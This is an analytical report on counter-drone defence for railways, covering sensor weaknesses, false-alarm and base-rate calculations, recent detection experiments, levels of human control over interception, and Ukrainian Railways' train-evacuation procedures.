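# Counter-drone systems for railways: detection errors, interception and the limits of automated response

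## Why railways are hard to defend, and how a counter-drone system works

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and a means of response to detect, follow, identify and stop an unmanned aircraft. Its buyers usually have a compact site to guard. In *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), researchers in the EU-funded COURAGEOUS project proposed a common way of testing these systems, with ten standard scenarios including a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant and an outdoor concert. None is a railway, and the closest in shape is a land border.

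Railways have become targets. Ukraine's state operator, Ukrainian Railways, reported more than 1,600 attacks on locomotives, stations and other infrastructure in the first eight months of 2026, according to ABP Live's *Ukraine Boosts Security Measures To Protect Rail Network* (2026). Countries at peace are worried too. Ukrainian Railways' chief executive, Oleksandr Pertsovskyi, said in an interview that the company already shares its experience of monitoring and protecting the airspace above the rails with Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway, according to krone.at's summary, *Kiew gibt Deutscher Bahn Tipps zur Drohnenabwehr*.

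### A long, thin and public network

Deutsche Bahn runs about 34,000 km of line. A company spokesman told the news agency dpa-AFX, for *Bahn setzt gegen Saboteure auf Technik*, that fencing all of it was unrealistic and that its size also made constant patrols difficult. Watching the air above it is harder still. *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), from the US Department of Homeland Security, lists the ranges that radar makers claim against the smallest class of drone, which run from about 1 km to about 10 km. A radar beside the line with a range of 5 km in both directions covers 10 km of railway. Covering the whole network would take about 3,400 of these radars, or about 17,000 with a range of 1 km, and more where hills, trees and buildings block their view. Pertsovskyi considers it impossible to protect tens of thousands of kilometres of line completely. A railway therefore has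 to pick a few stations and bridges to guard, carry equipment on the trains themselves, or use the sensors of a military that is already watching the whole sky.

Anything a defender brings down over a railway may land on trains, people on platforms or the overhead line. An airport can close its runways and an army base can keep strangers out, but a railway carries the public through the danger zone all day. In Ukraine, 80,000 to 90,000 people are on trains at any given moment, by the operator's count in The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian attacks on Ukraine's railways intensify* (2026). Others stand on platforms, and according to Deutsche Bahn (2020) its ICE expresses run through some stations at around 160 km/h. On electrified railways in Germany, the overhead line carries 15,000 volts and can kill a person who merely comes close.

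Some train control also relies on radio. Many European lines use the European Train Control System (ETCS), in which an onboard computer checks the train's speed and position against limits sent by trackside equipment. These limits may arrive through transponders between the rails, a cable loop or radio. Jamming overpowers a drone's control, video or navigation signals with stronger radio signals, so a defender has to know which frequencies the trains need before using it.

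### Thirty seconds at 300 km/h

Johannes Pinl, chief executive of the interceptor maker MARSS, told Defense News in 2025 that soldiers who once had several minutes to react to a drone now have, in some cases, 30 seconds. Pinl has a commercial interest in interceptors and was talking about troops, so his figure is useful for reasoning about a hard case but doesn't measure how much warning a railway would get.

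A train at 300 km/h travels 2,500 metres in 30 seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver brakes as soon as a warning arrives and the train slows by a steady 1 metre per second every second. After 30 seconds it has still travelled 2,050 metres and is moving at 192 km/h. It takes 83 seconds and about 3.5 km to stop.

Real signalling allows for much more. The table compares the distance covered in 30 seconds with the stopping distances that the European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) calculates for sample trains on a slight downhill slope. These stopping distances include time for the driver to react and margins for poor braking.

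| Train | Speed | Distance in 30 seconds | ETCS stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed passenger | 300 km/h | 2,500 m | 7,513 m |
| Three-coach passenger | 160 km/h | 1,333 m | 2,107 m |
| Freight, 400 m long | 160 km/h | 1,333 m | 2,961 m |
| Freight, 600 m long, slower-acting brakes | 100 km/h | 833 m | 2,189 m |

Even slower trains take a long time to stop. Deutsche Bahn gives 800 to 1,000 metres for a full emergency stop from 100 km/h, which takes about a minute at steady braking. A train also cannot swerve, and anyone with a map can tell where it will go next. Half a minute's warning may be enough to launch an interceptor at the drone, but the driver can do very little in that time, because stopping a train and getting people off takes minutes.

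### The aircraft

The cheapest threat is an ordinary camera drone from a shop, the type involved in most of the European incidents that the COURAGEOUS researchers reviewed. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small drone that a pilot steers through its camera, and it often carries explosives.

A Shahed-type drone is a far larger, long-range, one-way attack aircraft that carries an explosive charge. Interceptor drones, which catch, ram or destroy other drones in flight, have caught the propeller version. A British defence ministry notice quoted by Defense News describes jet-powered one-way drones that exceed 350 km/h and fly above 12,000 feet (about 3,700 metres). MARSS lists the top speed of its medium-range interceptor as 288 km/h, so the interceptor could meet such a jet head-on but could not catch it from behind.

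Russia has also put cameras on Shahed-type drones. The military expert Andrii Kharuk told The Kyiv Independent that this in effect makes them big FPV drones, which operators can guide towards moving trains at a range of roughly 100 to 120 km. Locomotives make good targets because they are hot. Vasyl Shevchenko, a former Ukrainian deputy transport minister quoted by ABP Live, called their heat signature almost impossible to miss and said that 50 kg of explosive can set off the several tonnes of fuel in a diesel locomotive.

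### From detection to response

Every counter-drone system follows the same five steps: detect, track, identify, decide and respond. DHS lists only four, leaving out the decision. This report includes it as a separate step because most of the argument about automation concerns it.

Detection occurs when a sensor reports that something may be there. How much it reports depends on its settings. DHS notes that some systems flag every object in view, including airliners and birds, while others are designed to alert the operator only to objects the software classifies as drones.

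To follow an object, the software strings successive reports together into a sensor track, the record of one moving object over time. A common tool for this is the Kalman filter. It predicts where the object should be next, compares that with the new measurement, and settles somewhere between the two:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the sensor is more reliable. If the software predicts that a drone will be at 1,000 metres, the radar measures 1,020 and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 1,006 metres. The prediction is wrong when a drone suddenly stops or dives, so some newer systems switch between several models of motion, such as hovering, hard manoeuvring and falling.

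Identification compares the object with a library of known drones or runs its features through a trained classifier. According to DHS, the industry uses "classification" to mean determining a drone's type, manufacturer or radio protocol, and "identification" to mean determining something as specific as its exact model. Neither establishes the pilot's intent.

A person or an automated system then decides how to respond. Electronic responses include jamming, sending false navigation signals and taking over the control link. Physical interception uses a net, collision, explosive, gunfire or laser. According to DHS, net guns have a reported range of at most 300 metres, and some are fired by hand and others automatically. US state and local responders most often find the pilot and ask them to land the drone, which doesn't work if the pilot is 100 km away. A railway can also respond without acting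 against the drone, such as by holding a train at a station or evacuating it.

Each step takes time. In DHS tests of one short-range radar, the median time to fix a drone's position was 31 seconds from the moment the radar had a clear line of sight to it. That would use up Pinl's half-minute before anyone had identified the drone. The radar located the drone at least once in 65% of flights, to within about 14 metres on average, and classified it correctly in 20 cases out of 132. These were small drones, and a Shahed-type aircraft should show up sooner, but the figures come from a government laboratory that had nothing to sell.

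### What the sensors measure and what they miss

The COURAGEOUS researchers also compared 144 counter-drone products. The last column gives the share that used each sensor; many products use several.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it typically misses or confuses | Share of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio receiver | Signals between drone and pilot | Drones that send no signals; crowded airwaves | 64% |
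| Radar | Distance, direction and speed, from echoes | Small or hovering drones; birds | 55% |
| Daylight camera | Shape and colour | Anything in darkness, fog or rain | 47% |
| Thermal camera | Heat from motors and batteries | Fine detail; drones against a warm background | 35% |
| Microphone | Sound of motors and propellers | Drones beyond a few hundred metres; anything in wind or traffic noise | 10% |

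Radar sends out radio pulses and measures an object's distance by timing the echo, which takes 20 millionths of a second to return from 3 km away. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed, and spinning rotors add a faint flutter that can help to separate a drone from a bird. Radar also picks up clutter, which is the echoes from ground, trees and buildings. Because clutter is mostly stationary, radars tend to filter out stationary objects, and the US Federal Aviation Administration warned in *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019) that they struggle with drones that hover or move only vertically.

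A radio receiver transmits nothing and can locate a drone very quickly. One that DHS tested took a median of 3 seconds to locate a drone in clear view, but the mean was 69 seconds, so a minority of cases must have taken far longer. A receiver cannot detect a drone that flies a programmed route without transmitting. Pilots can also steer through a mobile network, where the signal is mixed in with those of ordinary phones, or through an optical fibre that unreels behind the drone and emits no radio waves. Both methods are becoming more common, according to the US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*.

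Background radio noise also shortens the range of receivers. DHS measured a tenfold rise (10 decibels) inside a stadium during a match and estimated that it cuts a sensor's range to about 30%. Radio signals fade with the square of distance, so ten times the noise reduces the range to one divided by the square root of ten, or 0.32 of its original value. A main station at rush hour presumably has a similar effect. The FAA, writing about airports, listed power lines, circuit breakers and electric motors among the things that can interfere with these receivers, and an electrified railway has all of them along its whole length.

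Cameras give the evidence that people trust most, but they need something else to point them, and a distant drone takes up very little of the image. In one test video described by Ding, Ren and colleagues (2025) in *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology*, a small drone 150 metres away fills 6 by 3 pixels of a full high-definition frame. When a drone turns suddenly, its apparent size and shape change, and the software loses it. The FAA noted that automatic cameras can also turn away to follow a bird that crosses the picture.

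Microphones work without a line of sight, which is useful in a cutting or behind a building. But they reach a few hundred metres at best, and a jet-powered drone at 350 km/h crosses 300 metres in about three seconds. The other sensors also work less well at a distance. *EventRadar* (2026), a paper on a new type of optical sensor, lists clutter, reflections, radio silence and wind among the things that make a small drone hard to verify from far away.

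The usual remedy is to combine sensors. Radar, radio and acoustic sensors together direct a camera, and an operator uses the picture to confirm the detection. However, 53% of the products in the COURAGEOUS comparison relied on a single detection method.

### False alarms and missed drones

A system can be wrong in two directions.

| | System reports a hostile drone | System reports none in time |
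|---|---|---|
| **A hostile drone is coming** | Correct alarm | False negative: the system missed the drone, reported it too late or classed it as harmless |
| **No hostile drone is coming** | False positive: nothing is flying, or the object is harmless | Correct silence |

An alarm that comes too late for the intended response counts as a false negative. An alarm 30 seconds before impact may be early enough for an interceptor but is far too late for an evacuation.

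Adjusting a system to miss fewer drones usually produces more false positives, and vice versa. Suppose two sensors each catch 60% of drones and fail independently. If either can raise the alarm, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), but every false positive from either sensor also raises an alarm. If both must agree, most false positives disappear, but the pair catches only 36% of drones (0.6 × 0.6). Better sensors reduce both kinds of error, while changing the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other. The proportion of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate, the share of all observed objects that are hostile drones, which is tiny over a peacetime railway.

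How sensitive the detector should be depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only turns a camera, a false positive does almost no harm. If it stops a train, other trains are delayed too. Serhiy Vovk, director of Ukraine's Centre for Transport Strategies, said in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's strike near Poland put Ukraine's railway lifeline in focus* (2026) that an attack can delay a passenger train by six hours and hold up another five or six trains, all freight, for hours until the line has room for them. A false alarm should cause a shorter delay, but trains would still queue in the same way. If an alarm makes the system fire, whatever it fires can do damage where it lands.

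### Is it a drone, is it hostile, is it a danger to this train?

People often run these questions together under the word "threat". They need different evidence, and the answers can point in different directions.

Detecting a drone, with all the weaknesses described above, does not establish whether it is hostile. The FAA said in 2019 that detection systems could not determine intent or level of threat, and six years later the COURAGEOUS researchers still called telling benign from hostile drones a major challenge. Most flights near important sites are probably harmless, according to *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The COURAGEOUS team reviewed more than 200 European incidents and attributed 55% to people who broke the rules but did not necessarily mean harm, 25% to criminals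 and 10% to terrorists. These were only the incidents that somebody thought worth reporting, so the hostile share of all flights must be lower. Some drones over the rails belong to the railway itself. Deutsche Bahn regularly flies its own along high-speed lines such as Cologne–Frankfurt, and a list of authorised flights would settle more of these cases than a sharper camera would.

The danger to a particular train depends on where that train is and where it will be in a few minutes, which radar can't show. The railway may need to act quickly when a harmless inspection drone's battery is failing above the overhead line, but may not need to act on a hostile drone flying to a power station. Projecting a drone's track forward in a straight line is also not enough to judge the danger, because a live pilot can turn the drone towards a train within seconds. In *“Ukrzaliznytsia” gained access to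 military systems to monitor drones*, Dovhanyuk reported that Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described repeated cases in which a pilot steering a drone towards another facility saw a train below and turned to hit it.

### Who gives the order

Software does most of the detecting and tracking in any modern system, and few people object to that. They disagree about whether it should also decide to engage a target and then do so. Under human approval, the system can't engage a target until a person authorises it. Under human supervision, it engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, it picks a target and engages it without anyone able to authorise or stop it. One system can use different levels for different responses. For example, it might point a camera on its own but wait for approval before launching a net.

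Railways already let a machine overrule a person. When a train approaches a stopping point too fast, the European Train Control System (ETCS) warns the driver, allows a few more seconds, and then commands the brakes. Its safety target allows the equipment to fail to command necessary braking at most once in a billion hours. ETCS only has to compare a measured speed with a known limit, and unnecessary braking usually just delays the train. A counter-drone system has a harder task because it must infer what an object is and what its pilot intends, and launching an interceptor unnecessarily is more dangerous than delaying a train.

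Supervision also takes time. For a routine task with a clear display, ETCS allows a driver 9 seconds to respond to the first prompt to brake and another 4 before it intervenes. If a counter-drone operator used the same 13 seconds of a 30-second warning, 17 would remain, and an interceptor at 288 km/h would fly less than 1.4 km in that time. MARSS wants to test its interceptors against swarms, with one operator firing and managing several at once. If six were in the air, the operator would have an average of five seconds for each during a 30-second warning.

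## Two 2026 detection experiments and the false alarms they expose

An operator with five seconds for each interceptor has no time to check the original alarm, so much depends on how often alarms are right. Two experiments from 2026, one with radio receivers and one mostly with cameras, produced excellent overall scores but much poorer ones on the difficult cases alone.

### A controller without a drone

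A radio receiver can pick up a pilot's controller even when the drone is off. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether a detector could distinguish this case from one in which the drone is on, in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026).

The experiment used three consumer drones: a DJI Phantom 3 4K, a Hubsan H501S and a DJI Mavic Mini. Researchers recorded each one with its controller on and the drone off, and again with the two linked. They also recorded the background alone, including the building's Wi-Fi and any other radio signals. Twenty rounds produced 60 linked scans, 60 controller-only scans and 20 background scans. The tests took place indoors, with the antennas about 2 metres from the equipment.

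Two receivers stepped through slices of the 2.4 GHz and 5.8 GHz bands, listening to each slice for two seconds. The detector used only the average power in each slice. It compared how probable that power would be with and without a linked drone, and added up the results:

score = sum over slices of log [P(power | linked drone) / P(power | no linked drone)]

The detector confirmed a drone if the score passed a threshold. The team trained it on 19 of the 20 rounds and tested it on the other, repeating this until every round had been used for testing.

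The researchers first trained the detector without the controller-only scans. It confirmed 59 of the 60 linked scans and rejected all 20 background scans, for a balanced accuracy (the average of those two success rates) of 0.992. The same detector then wrongly confirmed a drone in 30 of the 60 controller-only scans.

The balanced accuracy of 0.992 did not reflect this problem because the calculation included no controller-only scans. If those scans had counted as negatives alongside the background scans, the detector would have correctly rejected 50 of 80 negatives, and its balanced accuracy would have been about 0.80. It had been trained to distinguish drone equipment from ordinary background, but not drones from controllers.

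The Phantom accounted for most of the wrong confirmations, with 19 in its 20 controller-only scans. The paper's breakdown gives 6 for the Hubsan and 2 for the Mavic, which makes 27 rather than 30, so at least one figure is wrong. When the Mavic was linked, the power in its clearest slice was 25.4 decibels higher than with the controller alone, about 350 times as strong. For the Hubsan the difference was 14.8 decibels, or 30 times. For the Phantom, in a follow-up with the pilot's phone connected, it was only 1.6 to 3.8 decibels, at most 2.4 times. The Phantom sends its video over Wi-Fi, in a band where the controller and phone are already transmitting, which probably explains the small difference.

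At a station, the same error could come from a hobbyist who has packed the drone away and left the controller on. The alarm would be a poor reason to send up an interceptor, but it might still be useful, because the controller could also belong to someone about to launch a drone, and police may want to talk to that person.

### Confirm, reject or defer

The team then retrained the detector with the controller-only scans included as negative examples. With a single threshold, the detector still confirmed a drone in 21 of the 60 scans.

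They then gave the detector two thresholds. It confirmed a drone if the score was above the upper threshold, rejected the scan if the score was below the lower one, and otherwise deferred to another scan, another sensor or a person. They set the upper threshold so that the detector would confirm at most 5% of the controller-only scans in the training data, and the lower one so that it would reject at most 5% of the linked scans.

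| Drones in the test | Rule | Linked drones confirmed | Controllers wrongly confirmed | Share of all scans deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | One threshold | 54 of 60 | 21 of 60 | None |
| All three | With deferral | 24 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 42% |
| Hubsan and Mavic | Either | 39 of 40 | 1 of 40 | None |
| Phantom | One threshold | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | None |
| Phantom | With deferral | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 50% |

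Across all three drones, the new rule prevented 18 false confirmations but also 30 correct ones. A deferred drone becomes a false negative only if nobody resolves the case in time.

With one threshold, the detector confirmed a Phantom exactly as often when the drone was off as when it was on. Its score contained almost no usable information about whether the Phantom was on. Deferring the decision stops the system from guessing but cannot add that information. For the Hubsan and the Mavic, the detector already distinguished on from off well, so deferral was unnecessary.

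Deferring a decision is more useful when better evidence will follow. With eight seconds of listening, the detector confirmed 85% of linked Mavics and deferred 30% of the Mavic scans. With twelve seconds, it confirmed 95% and deferred none. For the Phantom, it still confirmed 25% with the extra time and deferred slightly more scans.

In a timed test with the Hubsan and the Mavic, the eight-second scan took an average of 28.9 seconds from command to finish, because the equipment also had to start up, retune and store data. That is nearly all of the half-minute that Pinl described, and deferring once to scan again would bring the total to almost a minute. Purpose-built equipment would presumably be faster.

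The 42% does not predict what would happen at a real station, where receivers would record background most of the time. In the study, only one scan in seven was background. The study also covers just three models at very short range, and a detector that measured more than the signal's average power might do better. It is hard to know whether other detectors share the fault, because none of the public datasets that Upadhyay and colleagues reviewed has a label for a controller that is on while its drone is off.

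Gaps in the test data can hide a detector's tendency to miss drones as well as its tendency to raise false alarms. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026) describes a hypothetical security authority whose detector has performed well against fixed-wing drones, the only type it has faced. The developer also tuned it on fixed-wing data, so its record is little evidence of how well it will detect a drone with rotors.

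### Can a camera measure its own uncertainty?

A camera-based detector usually gives each object a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous. The image may contain strong evidence both for and against a drone, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. Evidential deep learning is an attempt to separate these cases. For each class, here drone and background, the neural network estimates an amount of evidence *e*, which is zero or more. Then:

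S = e(drone) + e + 2

probability of a drone = (e(drone) + 1) / S

uncertainty = 2 / S

If the network assigns 9 units of evidence to each class, S is 20, each class has a probability of 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.1. If it assigns none to either, the probabilities are still 0.5 but the uncertainty is 1. In principle, a system could act on detections with low uncertainty and defer the rest.

*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports University of Amsterdam tests of the method on three public datasets. One of these, TRIDENT, combines video, sound and radio recordings, and the software had to decide whether each quarter-second contained a drone. The evidential method raised accuracy from 92.4% to 97.2%, even though the researchers had added noise to the video and sound.

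The modified software did less well on AntiUAV600, a set of thermal videos in which it has to find and follow a drone. Accuracy fell from 0.572 to 0.562. In the 1,735 frames with no drone, it falsely marked one 290 times, compared with 80 times for the ordinary version. Discarding detections with high uncertainty removed one false detection and 17 correct ones.

The third dataset, MM-UAV, pairs colour and thermal video of very small drones. The researchers used it to check whether high uncertainty flags errors. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong detection had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. The uncertainty signal reached 0.96 to 0.97, and the ordinary detection score, used the same way, reached 0.96.

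Of the detections behind those very high figures, 85% were errors. The researchers had counted everything with a score above 0.001, including many objects that no working system would act on. It is easy to rank a smudge with a score of 0.01 as more doubtful than a clear drone. Among detections scoring at least 0.3, the threshold for actual use, the uncertainty signal reached 0.82 and the ordinary score 0.87. The margins of error overlap, so the new signal may not be worse, but there is no sign that it is better. At 0.82, if a real drone is paired with a false detection, the real drone looks more doubtful in about 18 of every 100 pairs, and these confident errors are the ones that could set off a response.

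The formulas may partly explain this result. In this test the network estimated evidence only for drones, and the background term stayed fixed, which is equivalent to setting e to 0 above. The uncertainty then equals 2 × (1 − probability of a drone), so for a single camera it adds no information to that probability. The ordinary score multiplies the same probability by an estimate of whether any object is present, so it is not very surprising that it did at least as well.

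Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) had already concluded in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that when these methods work well in practice, they do so despite poor estimates of uncertainty. The improvement on TRIDENT is consistent with that. The Amsterdam evidence is also limited, because the TRIDENT test had only 33 independent clips and the MM-UAV results come from one training run for each version. Other ways of estimating uncertainty may work better, but a railway shouldn't let a system defer or engage based on an uncertainty estimate until someone has tested that estimate on confident errors in similar surroundings.

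Surroundings strongly affect how well a detector works. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) of the German Aerospace Center trained detectors on several sets of thermal images and tested them on the others. On one set, 3% of detections were false when the detector had trained on images from the same collection, but up to 76% were false when it had trained on a different collection. The detector that missed the fewest drones on that set still missed 42% of them, and 37% of its detections were false. Only 3% of a larger model's detections were false, but it missed 54% of the drones. These results are for single images, and software that follows an object over time could recover some of the missed drones.

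### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Most frames in drone-detection datasets show a drone. In the AntiUAV600 test, a drone was visible in 97% of frames. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used a related dataset with a drone in about 94% of the colour frames and 99% of the thermal ones. Drones are very rare over a peacetime railway, so most frames recorded there would show none.

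Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(hostile | alarm) = P(alarm | hostile) × P(hostile) / [P(alarm | hostile) × P(hostile) + P(alarm | harmless) × P(harmless)]

A hypothetical system watches a million objects, of which one in 10,000 is a hostile drone. It raises an alarm for 99% of the hostile drones (its sensitivity) and 1% of the harmless objects (its false-alarm rate).

- There are 100 hostile drones, and 99 of them cause an alarm.
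- There are 999,900 harmless objects, and 9,999 of them cause an alarm.
- The total is 10,098 alarms, and 99 / 10,098 is 0.98%.

About one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the system classified 99% of all objects correctly. Its maker could truthfully advertise that figure, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%.

Better sensitivity would barely help, because even if the system caught every hostile drone, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 0.98% to 0.99%. If its false-alarm rate instead fell from 1% to 0.01%, about half of all alarms would be real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for attacks on computers and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

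A false-alarm rate that low is difficult to prove. If a system makes no errors in N independent tests, its true error rate is below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) applies this rule to driverless cars. To show a rate below 0.01%, a tester would have to present about 30,000 harmless objects without a false alarm. The system at George Mason correctly rejected all 20 background scans, but that result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

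The rate also needs a unit, because "one per cent" could refer to objects, flights or seconds of monitoring. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) describes a microphone-based detector built at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology. The detector judges one second of sound at a time, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about 36 false alarms an hour when no drone is present. A line with 100 such microphones would get about 3,600 an hour, although software would normally merge neighbouring alarms before displaying them. On recordings of road traffic that the detector had not trained on, its false-alarm rate stayed close to 1%, so error rates don't always rise as much in a new place as they did for the thermal cameras.

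### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the hypothetical system gets a second sensor with the same error rates and raises an alarm only if both sensors detect a hostile drone. If their errors are independent, both will detect a hostile drone 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), and both will mistake a harmless object for one 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). Of the million objects, 98 hostile drones and 100 harmless objects now cause alarms. The share of real alarms rises from 1% to almost 50%, but the system misses about one more drone.

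Errors are often not independent. If each sensor has a false-alarm rate of *p* and the correlation between their errors is *r* (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), a formula from Gottschalk and colleagues for two detectors failing at once gives:

P(both wrong) ≈ r × p + p²

With *p* at 1% and a weak correlation of 0.1, the result is 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent sensors. The second sensor then leaves about 1,100 false alarms instead of 100. The table shows how this changes the share of alarms that are real, assuming for simplicity that the sensors' misses remain independent.

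| Hostile share of all objects | One sensor | Two sensors, independent errors | Two sensors, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 8% |

The share of objects that are hostile, shown in the first column, affects the reliability of an alarm as much as the equipment does. During a raid on a Ukrainian junction, perhaps one object in ten is hostile, and nine out of ten alarms from a single sensor with these error rates would be correct. Over a quiet line in Germany, almost all of the same sensor's alarms would be false. A good record in war therefore does not show that a system's alarms would be reliable in peacetime.

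A correlation of 0.1 may be optimistic. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to classify the same images and found correlations of around 0.6 between their errors, even when the two networks had different designs and separate training data. At 0.6, only 1.6% of alarms in the one-in-10,000 case would be real, hardly better than with one sensor. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply directly to physically different sensors. Giving the networks different views of the same object lowered the correlation, but not enough to treat their errors as independent.

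### Why sensors often fail together

Cameras as well as radar can mistake birds for drones, especially at long range or in poor visibility, according to *SimD3* (2026), a paper on synthetic training images. Using radar to direct the camera can make this worse, because the camera then sees only objects that already looked like drones on radar. Its false-alarm rate on those objects is likely to be higher than the rate its maker measured.

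Radar software can use an object's movement, as well as rotor flutter, to tell birds from drones, according to *AirGuard* (2026), a paper on radar built into mobile phone networks. But a second radar measurement of the same bird is not independent evidence.

A railway's surroundings can also affect several sensors at once. Wind makes noise in the microphones and shakes the trees beside the line, which creates moving clutter on radar. Buildings also create radar clutter and make drones harder for thermal cameras to detect. One detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed 22% of drones against the sky but 64% against buildings. It also missed 65% of drones that were close in temperature to their background, compared with 38% of the others. A drone flying low in front of a warm station building could escape both the radar and the thermal camera for related reasons, so the assumption that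 misses are independent is also doubtful.

Pairs of sensors that measure different things should do better, since a bird doesn't sound like a drone. The Fraunhofer detector mistook chainsaws for drones in 16% of one-second clips and insects in 14%, so crews cutting back vegetation beside a line could set it off repeatedly. A chainsaw probably wouldn't register as a drone on radar. However, the microphones have a short range: they detected 99% of drone sounds within 50 metres, 52% between 100 and 150 metres, and 3% between 150 and 200 metres. If both sensors had to detect a drone before the system raised an alarm, the alarm would come only when the drone was almost overhead, even with a radar range of several kilometres. Reuter and colleagues suggest instead using the microphone as a sensitive early cue for other sensors, with a looser threshold than it would need alone.

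Two cameras pointing at the same scene are a weaker combination. On MM-UAV, Golovchits and colleagues took a simple average of the two cameras' evidential probabilities instead of using the original software's method of combining colour and thermal images. The share of drones found rose from 78.5% to 80.8%, but false positives rose from 3,839 to 6,690. They also tried Dempster–Shafer fusion, a more elaborate rule that gives more weight to the sensor with more evidence. On TRIDENT, it was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 97.2% for simple averaging, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

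Sensors also share software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that redundancy works fairly well when, for example, sunlight blinds a camera but the radar still works. Redundancy can fail when data arrive late or the sensors are misaligned, because each sensor still appears to be working normally. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) reports a simpler fault in its own system. Given only background noise, three detectors all correctly reported no drone, but the software combined their answers into a threat score of 0.68 because it treated their confidence that no drone was present as confidence that one was.

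Deferral to a person works best after a second sensor has checked the first one's alarms. In the one-in-10,000 example, the first sensor would pass 10,098 objects to the second. If the two sensors' errors were independent, 198 would remain for a person to examine, about half of them real drones. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1, nearly 1,200 would remain. A hostile drone keeps flying while a person examines the alarm, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens if time runs out. The default could be not to launch an interceptor, and to hold a train that is already standing in a station.

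## Ukrainian Railways: when a drone warning stops a train

Ukrainian Railways (Ukrzaliznytsia) stops trains about 200 times a day because of drones, a response that does not affect the drones themselves. *Ruské drony ochromujú ukrajinské železnice* (ta3, 2026) cites company figures that 5,831 trains were evacuated because of drones in September 2026. Drones then hit only a tiny fraction of those trains, but this does not mean that the other warnings were wrong or that the stops were a waste of time.

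### The scale of the attacks

The company counted 1,195 Russian attacks on the railway in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined (Lister and Tarasova-Markina, *Russia targets another critical part of Ukraine’s infrastructure*, 2026). The monthly count rose from 134 in January 2026 to 166 in February and 206 in March (The Kyiv Independent, *As Russian attacks on Ukraine's railways intensify, passenger trains now targets*, 2026). The 2026 total passed 1,600 by the end of August, which implies about 220 attacks a month from April to August.

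Outside observers count far fewer attacks than the railway does. The French analyst Clément Molin found 42 strikes in March, about a fifth of the railway's figure, according to Focus' *Из-за угрозы удара РФ эвакуировали пассажиров поезда "Днепр-Киев"* (2026). He presumably included only strikes that he could confirm from public evidence. He counted 45 in August and 42 in the first 18 days of September. The UN human rights office verified 142 attacks in the six months to May and 130 in the next four. Although the methods differ, the counts all show that attacks have become more frequent.

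Oleksandr Shevchenko, the railway's deputy head of passenger services, told researchers for Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2026) that Russia at first struck mainly infrastructure but in 2026 turned increasingly to locomotives and moving passenger trains. Russia has damaged or destroyed more than 500 locomotives since the 2022 invasion, over 300 of them in 2026. Ukraine can't simply borrow replacements, because its rails are further apart than those in most of Europe. It also lacks about 10% of the locomotive crews it needs, according to Serhiy Vovk of the Centre for Transport Strategies. He told The Kyiv Independent that training a qualified driver takes more than a year.

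### How a warning reaches the driver

The railway has one central and 15 regional monitoring teams working around the clock. *Russian Attacks on Civilian Trains Surge* (Beaudemont, 2026) described the procedure after a company press conference in March. The teams use radar data and other military intelligence to follow each drone or missile and compare its path with the positions of moving trains. If it threatens a particular train, the centre contacts that train's dispatcher, who alerts the driver and the train manager. The manager then radios the conductors. While the train is still slowing down, they tell passengers to dress, gather their children and pick up their phones and documents. Suitcases stay behind because they can block the corridor.

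The train manager doesn't decide alone whether to evacuate. On 13 September, a train from Kyiv to Kamianets-Podilskyi stopped at about 6 a.m. amid loud explosions. One passenger complained that she had received no clear instructions and had got off three hours later on her own initiative. According to Novyny.LIVE's *Евакуація в потягах УЗ* (2026), the company replied that its regional monitoring teams determine what each train does, and that a stop during an alert does not always require people to leave. Dovhanyuk reported that when a threat is less urgent, the railway changes the timetable without evacuating anyone.

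Crews cannot force anyone off the train. If a passenger refuses to leave, the conductor repeats the warning and then goes, keeping the doors open in case the passenger decides to follow. At Slatyne station on 24 March, the crew and many passengers reached a shelter before a drone hit their train. The strike killed a 61-year-old who had reportedly refused to leave.

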